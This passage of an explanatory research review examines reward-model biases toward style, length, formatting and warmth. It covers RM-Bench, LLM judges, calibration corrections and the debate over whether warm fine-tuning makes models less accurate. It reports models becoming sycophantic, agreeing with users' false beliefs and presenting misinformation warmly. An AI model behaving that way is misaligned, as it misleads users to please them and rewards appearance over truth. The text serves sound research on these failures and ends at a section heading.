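Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for use with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on four versions of each pair: the chosen and the rejected answer, each with high and low confidence. The loss for a pair is

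−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

It is small when the reward model prefers high confidence in the chosen answer and low confidence in the rejected one.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

r = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

Here q is the answer's score without the statement of confidence, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 0.2, an answer with a score of 1.0 receives 1.64 if it states 90% confidence and 0.36 if it states 10%. The order reverses for an answer with a score of −0.6, which receives −1.24 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 10%.

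The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The table shows Llama3-8B's results when it answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: error | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: error | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
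|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 46.5% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 44.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 44.6% |

Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO generally made calibration worse, but in these two tests calibration improved slightly, partly because accuracy rose. In the third row, the policy had to state its confidence in some of its training answers, and the uncorrected reward model scored those statements. Calibration on both tests was then worse than before reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality.

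Both corrections reduced the error. On CommonsenseQA, though, the policy's stated confidence did not become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After both ordinary PPO and PPO-C, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. PPO-C seems to have reduced the error there mostly by making the policy less confident in general.

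Neither correction requires anyone to know which answers are true, so both are easy to apply, but they also reproduce the reward model's mistakes about quality, including any caused by warmth. In the example of the four answers about colds, the scores were 2.7 for the correct warm answer, 1.5 for the wrong warm one, 1.2 for the correct plain one and 0 for the wrong plain one, with an average of 1.35. If that were the running average, PPO-C would treat the wrong warm answer as better than usual and the correct plain one as worse. Stating complete confidence would then raise the wrong warm answer's score from 1.5 to 1.65 and lower the correct plain one's from 1.2 to 1.05.

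## Benchmarks that set correctness against style

Rewriting an answer in a different tone shows how far the tone moves its score. To measure how often such a change lifts a false answer above a true one, researchers can instead pair correct answers in a plain style with wrong answers in a more appealing style, then count how often a reward model scores the correct answer higher. RM-Bench, the test set with the Schrödinger's cat example, does this for length and formatting.

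### How RM-Bench pairs its answers

Liu and colleagues collected prompts in four domains: chat, code, maths and safety. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, guided by examples such as a sentence that gives the knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two. Human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the altered version wrong. For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For safety, the correct answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, so these scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy.

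GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. The researchers had the model remove the markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs per prompt, and these pairs fall into three levels of difficulty.

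| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy in each cell is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model scores the correct answer higher than the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. In the hard case, the wrong answer is always more elaborate.

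For the reward model FsfairX, accuracy on the chat prompts was 93.3% in the easy case, 72.1% in the normal case and 18.6% in the hard case. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, FsfairX therefore preferred it more than four times out of five. The model with the best overall average in the original tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% but managed only 46.6% in the hard case. (The paper's abstract calls 46.6% an "average performance", but it is the hard-case figure.)

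Some of these failures may reflect a preference for fuller answers. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the wrong answers with markdown average 489. The longer answer usually contains many true statements alongside its error, and a rater could reasonably find it more useful overall. This explanation works less well for code and maths, where an answer that fails the check has little value. Yet Skywork's hard-case accuracy was 30.7% for code and 28.4% for maths, both lower than its 33.9% for chat.

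A reward model can score low in the hard case even if it gives style little weight. If the error barely lowers the reward, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, even a slight preference for formatting will decide the comparison.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with four reward models from one series. The reward models that were more accurate on hard chat cases produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. Across maths, code and safety tasks, policy performance correlated at 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and at 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With so few reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

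### What an average can hide

Each difficulty level covers three of the nine pairings, so the overall score is the average of the easy, normal and hard scores. Very different reward models can have nearly the same average.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: picks the more elaborate answer, or the correct one if styles match | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
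| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| Invented: unaffected by style | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The invented model in the top row never scores a correct answer above a more elaborate wrong one, but it would have ranked 12th among the 36 models in the original results. SOLAR does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, which suggests that it scores plain answers more highly. A good hard-case score is therefore not enough to show that a reward model judges content well. Such a model should have high accuracy in the normal case and similar accuracy in the other two.

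If only the average A is known, the hard-case score could be as low as 3A − 200, because the other two scores cannot exceed 100. An average of 80% allows a hard-case score of 40%, and only averages above 83.3% guarantee that the hard-case score is above chance. Some recent papers, including *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), report RM-Bench accuracy for each domain, averaged over difficulty levels.

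An average can also hide an improvement. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the preference pairs used in training to make a reward model less sensitive to style. Its accuracy on hard cases rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but its average accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4% because accuracy on easy cases fell from 87.6% to 73.6%.

Averaging over domains causes a similar problem. Before the change, the same model's hard-case accuracy was 29.9% on chat, 29.1% on code and 21.4% on maths, but about 89% on safety. Without the safety prompts, its average hard-case accuracy would have been about 27% instead of 42%.

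### Newer scores in the hard case

The best reward models have improved greatly since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported results for eight new reward models, trained on up to 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had selected and checked.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
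| Smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' model before reweighting (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |

The V2 figures are the developer's own, but in September 2026 Wang and colleagues described the series as the state of the art for resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. The best model's score shows that a reward model that outputs a single number can pass this test. But the problem persists in Wang and colleagues' starting model, which was trained on about 75,000 public preference pairs and has scores similar to those from 2024.

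A high RM-Bench score also doesn't rule out a bias in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from the V2 series, on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a verbose correct answer (477).

An older model chose the correct answer more often when that answer was verbose, but several newer models chose it less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers had overcorrected. On RM-Bench, by contrast, the best V2 model was slightly more accurate when the correct answer was the longer one. This may be because RM-Bench's longer answers contain useful detail, whereas the verbose maths answers were short solutions that a language model had padded.

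### How LLM judges treat factual errors

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied LLM judges using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, without telling it how to weight the criteria. They then measured how closely models' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation for four judges.

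| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style scores correlated almost perfectly with the verdict, and correctness scores also correlated highly with it. These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdict. Better models tend to be better in several ways at once, and Feuer and colleagues note that the criteria are not independent. A judge might also choose an answer first and then rate its style to match.

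A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the answers. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, made one type of edit at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. To make an answer wrong, they changed one important fact by hand, for example by saying that something never holds when it always does. For the other edits, a language model was told to rewrite the answer without changing its factual claims.

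| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

If the original answers had won half their comparisons, the versions with a false fact would have won about 44% and the sarcastic versions 2%. So a polite assistant that got facts wrong would have scored far above a rude one that got them right.

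The edits were not equally severe, though. The sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer, and the researchers asked for it to be obnoxious, while the wrong version changed a single fact. GPT-4o-mini might have penalized a milder tone much less. It may have penalized errors only slightly because it failed to detect them, or because it detected them but gave them little weight. Asking it to mark errors in each answer would have shown which.

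The four judges in the correlation test, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. On RM-Bench, the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper lists averages of 73.1% for GPT-4o, 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 83.9% for a 2025 judge from the RM-R1 series, which reasons in writing before it decides. Judges have evidently improved at this task, but the averages are not enough to tell how much of the weakness remains. A judge that averages 74.5% could score as low as 23.5% in the hard case, and one that averages 83.9% could score as low as 51.7%.

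### A benchmark on which style seemed to matter little

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet a particular user's stated needs and the other to avoid meeting them. The best model tested chose the suitable answer at most 76% of the time in any subject area.

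To check whether style revealed the suitable answer, the researchers trained two simple classifiers without access to content. One used the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy in any subject area.

Ma and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that reward models were responding to meaning rather than to superficial cues.

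The classifier result is less reassuring than it seems, because classifiers that saw only style did about as well as the reward models. In the paraphrase test, the reward models' accuracy on the original answers ranged from 59.5% to 68.0%. The classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark, but a score near 65% still shows that style carried some information about which answer was suitable.

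The paraphrase result would be unsurprising even if tone strongly affected the scores. In the example of the cold, the correct plain answer scores 1.2 and the wrong warm one 1.5. A paraphrase might turn "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough" into "Sorry to hear you're unwell", which is just as warm. Both scores would stay roughly the same, so the reward model would still score the wrong answer higher, and its accuracy would not change even though tone caused the mistake.

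A neutral paraphrase changes both answers in ways unrelated to correctness, so any difference in warmth between them largely remains. A benchmark that sets style against correctness deliberately changes that difference by giving the wrong answer the more appealing style. Average accuracy can also hide changes in how individual pairs are ranked. If paraphrasing corrected the ranking of 10% of pairs and made another 10% wrong, accuracy would stay the same.

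Ma and colleagues reasonably used paraphrasing to check their benchmark for telltale phrases. But human raters gave high marks for factual accuracy to both the suitable answers, which averaged at least 4.9 out of 5, and the others, which averaged at least 4.5. The results are therefore about how well an answer suits a user, so they do not contradict the failures on RM-Bench.

### The missing test of warmth against correctness

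None of these benchmarks varies warmth and factual correctness independently. The only style features RM-Bench varies are length and markdown, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding others. EVALUESTEER varies warmth, but its questions about values have no correct answers. *RMGAP* (2026) holds correctness fixed and varies only style, to test whether reward models can follow different preferences. The best of 24 models chose the intended answer in about 70% of pairs.

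The closest parallel concerns confidence, though hedges carry content as well as tone. Fein and colleagues wrote correct and incorrect answers to knowledge and reasoning questions both directly and with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. All five also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

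Adding sympathy instead of hedges would avoid that problem. Each question would need four answers like those about the cold. A reward model with the weights used earlier would rank the four pairings as follows.

| | Wrong, plain (0) | Wrong, warm (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain (1.2) | Correct answer preferred | Wrong answer preferred |
| Correct, warm (2.7) | Correct answer preferred | Correct answer preferred |

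It would average 75% accuracy, scoring 100% when the tones matched and 0% in the hard case. A reward model that favours a cooler, more professional manner, as some did in EVALUESTEER, would struggle with the opposite pairing, a correct warm answer against a wrong plain one. A fair test would therefore report accuracy separately for the two mixed pairings. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for each would be no more than about three percentage points.

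The warm answers would also tend to be longer. A third version could control for this by adding a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "You asked whether antibiotics would help with a cold." Some tests of warm language models add emotion to the question instead. That would not replace these comparisons, because it changes the situation the answer has to address.

Researchers could also test for leakage by asking an LLM judge to rate only accuracy, or by using a reward model that scores correctness separately.

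A separate correctness score is useful only if it responds to errors. Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, and found that its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

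## Whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate

A reward model that favours warmth will make the policy warmer. Whether the policy also becomes less accurate depends partly on whether it can change its tone without changing its claims. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) found that five models gave more wrong answers after they were trained to sound warm. A reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026), argued that the root cause was the training data, not the warmth.

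The main experiments in both studies used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without a reward model. They test whether tone and accuracy can be separated in the policy, and do not measure leakage in scoring. The result still matters for reward models because, if tone and accuracy are linked in the policy, a reward model that judges accuracy perfectly could make the policy less accurate by also rewarding warmth.

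### Training on warm rewrites

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies as if a very close friend had written them. They told it to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and use informal language, while keeping every fact and adding little length. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

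They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the warm replies ("B" stands for billions of parameters). They trained for ten passes through the data but tested the versions saved after two, when warmth began to level off. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

The original and warm versions answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked their free-text answers right or wrong. The researchers told it to accept an answer if any part matched the correct one, so chattiness alone should not have counted as an error. In a check of 235 answers, it agreed with one researcher 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time.

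Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for model and task. The original models made few errors on some tasks, so this was an average relative increase of about 60%.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

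In another version, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Most of that gap was already there without the false belief, so only about 3.6 points represent extra sycophancy.

### The abstract's 10 to 30 points

The abstract of the *Nature* paper puts the increase in the warm models' error rates at 10 to 30 points, much more than 7.43. A breakdown by model in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), helps to explain the difference. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost after warm training, averaged over the four tasks.

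| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The preprint lists 18 versions of the questions for each model, including some with remarks about anger, happiness, closeness and high stakes. Accuracy losses exceeded 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and version, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the worst-affected models and conditions, and 7.43 points is a better estimate for an ordinary question.

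The effect of sadness also varied. It widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

The figure changed again in the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), in which Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner wrote that the warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model is wrong 20% of the time, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 22%, whereas an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30%.

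### Checks on length, ability and refusals

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly less accurate. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warm training only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The warm models had not lost their general abilities either. They did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may damage smaller models more easily.

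Refusals could have distorted the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the error rates for every task except disinformation. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of roughly 14,000 MedQA prompts, while the warm version refused 50. Even if the warm version got all the extra answers wrong, this would add at most four points to its error rate on MedQA and about one point to its average over the four tasks.

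### Cold training on the same conversations

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the warm replies to be direct, concise and unemotional. They then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on these cold replies.

The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, or more so. The table shows accuracy for the two models in the preprint.

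| Model and question | Original | Cold training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, plain question | 82.6% | 81.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-32B, sadness and false belief | 76.9% | 76.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-70B, plain question | 78.3% | 85.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama-70B, sadness and false belief | 72.0% | 76.1% | 61.7% |

All these versions trained on the same conversations, so the style of the replies must be part of the reason the warm models did worse.

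It is less certain that warmth itself caused the difference. The cold replies were also more concise and had gone through GPT-4o twice, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in other ways. A cold style may also improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama-70B. Comparing warm models with cold ones would then exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy relative to a neutral tone.

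The researchers also used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to ask models to be warm without further training. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5% on plain questions but fell by up to 12 points when users stated false beliefs.

### The reply's control without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues objected that nobody had trained the models on the original ShareGPT replies. This control would show how much accuracy a model loses from training on the conversations before they are rewritten.

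They prepared three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They kept the original replies in the first and rewrote all of them with the warmth prompt from the Oxford study in the second. In the third, they adapted the tone to the topic. It was direct for facts, maths and code, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional requests.

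They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. GPT-4o wrote the answers, either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone suited to each subject.

The researchers trained three models on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. The table averages the scores they reported for the three models. MASK measures honesty under pressure, for example when a user asks for an article proving that the moon landings were a hoax. CounselBench rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5.

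| Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | MASK | CounselBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 64% | 50% | 3.66 |
| ShareGPT, original replies | 49% | 69% | 59% | 46% | 3.16 |
| ShareGPT, all warm | 50% | 71% | 59% | 55% | 4.26 |
| ShareGPT, adapted tone | 48% | 71% | 60% | 70% | 3.28 |
| Task-specific, all warm | 55% | 76% | 64% | 35% | 3.60 |
| Task-specific, adapted tone | 56% | 74% | 61% | 52% | 3.61 |

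Training on the original replies lowered accuracy on the three factual tests by 5 to 7 points. Training on warm replies lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, so warmth did not reduce accuracy further on average. The effect of warmth varied by model on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points lower than the versions trained on original replies, while the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

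With the task-specific data, most of the accuracy loss disappeared even when every answer was warm. Adapting the tone didn't improve results further on the factual tests, but it raised the average honesty score from 35% for the uniformly warm models to 52%.

The task-specific experiment changed several things at once, which makes its result harder to interpret. Its dataset was less than a third the size of the other one and included training questions from MedQA. Better preparation for the tests cannot fully explain the result, though, because accuracy also held up on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which supplied no training questions.

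The training may also have preserved accuracy because it hardly made the models warmer. Their average empathy score on CounselBench fell from 3.66 to 3.60, whereas warm ShareGPT training had raised it to 4.26. Shi and colleagues consider CounselBench a narrow measure. They also trained their own empathy evaluators and used GPT-4o and Gemini as judges. The warm-trained models scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons on these measures, though often by small margins.

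### Whether the two studies conflict

The reply shows that training on ordinary ShareGPT responses can reduce accuracy. In the Oxford study, models trained on ShareGPT conversations to respond coldly kept their accuracy. These results can both be true because the studies differed in the amount of training, what the models learned to imitate, model size and how the models answered.

Two passes through 1,617 conversations amount to 3,234 examples. The models in the reply were trained on nearly five times as many examples, and each example changed them more because the learning rate was twice the one that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. This heavier training could cause general damage that the lighter training did not.

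The control responses came from different sources as well. The cold responses were GPT-4o's rewrites, while the "no-tone" responses in the reply were ChatGPT's originals, from 2023 or earlier. Training a newer model to imitate older answers could lower its accuracy. Rewriting might also have improved those answers and so hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth, much as GPT-4o's typo corrections distorted the single-rewrite estimates that RATE was designed to fix.

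The adapted-tone version partly tests this second possibility. Its replies were also rewritten, but most of the factual ones were direct. If polish had been hiding a large drop in accuracy caused by warmth, the adapted-tone models should have clearly beaten the warm ones on the factual tests, but they did not.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, and its results in the two are compatible. In the Oxford study, it lost just 0.3 points on plain questions after warm training. Its large losses came when users expressed sadness, and the researchers did not train a cold version of it for comparison. The reply did not test larger models such as Qwen-32B, for which the evidence against warmth is strongest.

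The format of the questions may matter most. In the reply, TruthfulQA offered two options, MedQA was multiple choice, and TriviaQA required an exact match. A model that has to pick a letter has little room to soften a correction or go along with a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change on multiple-choice questions. Their evidence of harm comes from free-text answers, such as one in which a warm model introduced Hitler's supposed escape to Argentina as an "intriguing piece of history".

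Shi and colleagues also tested sycophancy differently, using questions of opinion about politics, philosophy and research on language processing, most of which have no correct answer. Llama avoided the user's view on only 3.7% of these questions before any training, which left little room for it to get worse. They didn't test any of their fine-tuned models on the combination of free text and a stated false belief, which did the most harm in the Oxford study.

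The reply therefore weakens the claim that warm training causes all of the accuracy loss in every model, but it does not explain the gap between the warm and cold versions of Qwen-32B. To settle more of the dispute, an experiment could train the Oxford models on four sets of replies to the same conversations (original, neutrally rewritten, warm and cold) and test each resulting model in both formats.

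### Warmth added by a prompt

Some of the reply's own results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy. Before the fine-tuning experiments, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B eight system prompts. This involved no training, so a mismatch between training data and tests cannot explain the differences.

| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, brief and unemotional | 73.2% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
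| GPT-4o-mini, warm throughout | 62.0% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm only when the topic is emotional | 74.6% | 83.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, brief and unemotional | 66.4% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm throughout | 69.2% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm only when the topic is emotional | 69.6% | 79.5% | 61.8% |

With the uniformly warm prompt, taken from the Oxford study, Llama scored 16 points lower on TruthfulQA and 12 points lower on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini scored 11 points lower on TriviaQA, though Shi and colleagues note that exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

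These prompts change more than tone. The warm prompt also raised Llama's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 39.0% to 64.6%. The researchers attribute this to the prompt's detailed instructions, which they say helped the model organize its reasoning. The third prompt told the models never to sacrifice accuracy for warmth, so that instruction may have contributed to its better results, along with its more limited use of warmth.

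### EMOFACT and emotional questions

Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT to test whether emotional remarks affect accuracy. It contains 1,664 questions from ten of their tests. Each question appears in its original form and in eight versions that add a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after it. The remarks don't change the question or its correct answer. For example, one version of a maths problem about typing speed ends with the user saying they are "drowning in despair".

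They tested Llama and DeepSeek before task-specific training and after each of the two kinds. Emotional remarks lowered accuracy on Medical-o1, a test of medical reasoning, in five of the six cases. The largest drop, from 43% to 29%, was in Llama before task-specific training, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by up to 5 points and did not improve in any case.

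Unlike in the Oxford results, sadness did not harm the warm-trained models more than the original models. On Medical-o1, it lowered Llama's score by 14 points before warm training and by 5 after. It lowered DeepSeek's by 9 points before and 4 after.

This is weak evidence against the Oxford finding, because EMOFACT has only 100 Medical-o1 questions and the models tested were the ones whose empathy scores had barely changed. The position of the remark also mattered. The Oxford study put the remark first, and in that position the untrained Llama lost only 1 point on Medical-o1, compared with 26 points when the remark came last.

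Emotional remarks improved honesty on MASK in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion may prompt more careful responses. Alternatively, the models may have attended to the user's distress and put less effort into the false article.

### Rewarding empathy directly

A preliminary experiment in the reply's appendix comes closer to how reward models are used. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. For each of 3,000 emotional messages, the model wrote eight completions, each a short analysis of the user's situation followed by a response.

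The judge rated how well the analysis captured the user's perspective, how warmly the reply was expressed and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of the three ratings after rescaling:

E = 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean penalizes a single low rating more than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.58 but a harmonic mean of 0.45. The full reward also included a penalty for very long answers and a smaller term for general quality.

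| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench (empathy, 1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK (honesty) | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |

The policy's empathy score rose, while its scores for factual recall and honesty fell. Its other factual and maths scores hardly changed, so the loss of accuracy was not general.

The experiment covers one model and one training run. MASK has only 125 prompts, so the fall in honesty amounts to seven or eight prompts and could be due to chance. The researchers also did not run the same training with a reward for something other than empathy, so the losses could come from reinforcement learning on emotional conversations in general. Shi and colleagues raised the same objection to the Oxford study.

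The reward gave the policy little incentive to stay accurate. The quality term included an accuracy rating, but the judge had no reference answer to check against, and the training messages were about emotional situations rather than factual questions. Shi and colleagues propose testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

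## Correcting the preference data and the scores

If a reward model scores responses too highly for being warm, a developer can change the preference data and retrain the model, or adjust its scores without retraining. Researchers have tried both, mostly to correct for length and formatting, which are easier to study than warmth because a program can count words and bullet points.

### How little biased data is needed

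Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately added a formatting bias to a preference dataset. They deleted every UltraFeedback pair in which either answer contained bold type or a list, then added a few pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting.

To measure the resulting bias, they had each reward model score 200 new pairs that differed only in bold type or only in the use of lists. A model with no formatting bias would score the formatted version higher about half the time. The bold and list columns come from separate training runs.

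| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The few added pairs probably had such a large effect because the researchers had deleted all the other formatted answers, so nothing else in the data contradicted them. A few biased labels about warmth would matter less in an ordinary dataset, where warm answers are common and are sometimes rejected.

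Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs for best-of-n selection. With up to 256 candidates, selection raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also trained a policy that had seldom used bold type, and tested it on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

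| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO, three rounds with fresh answers | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

Formatting increased most when the reward model kept scoring new answers from the changing policy. Accuracy changed much less, and the only clear drop was 3.3 points on GSM8K after PPO.

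The added pairs may not explain the whole increase, because this comparison doesn't include a policy trained with a reward model that was itself trained without them. Another team trained the same starting policy with a different reward model, and the resulting policy used bold type in 41.5% of its answers. In a separate test on another policy, however, bold type increased more when the reward model's data included added bold pairs than when it didn't.

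Deleting the biased pairs is the simplest remedy, but it also discards useful data. Removing every pair with bold type or lists eliminated 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on its safety questions. Deletion also didn't fully remove the bias, because after DPO training with a reward model whose data contained no bold type or lists, a policy still used both more often than before. Deletion would be even less practical for warmth, since most chatbot answers are at least slightly warm.

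### Adding examples in which the biased answer loses

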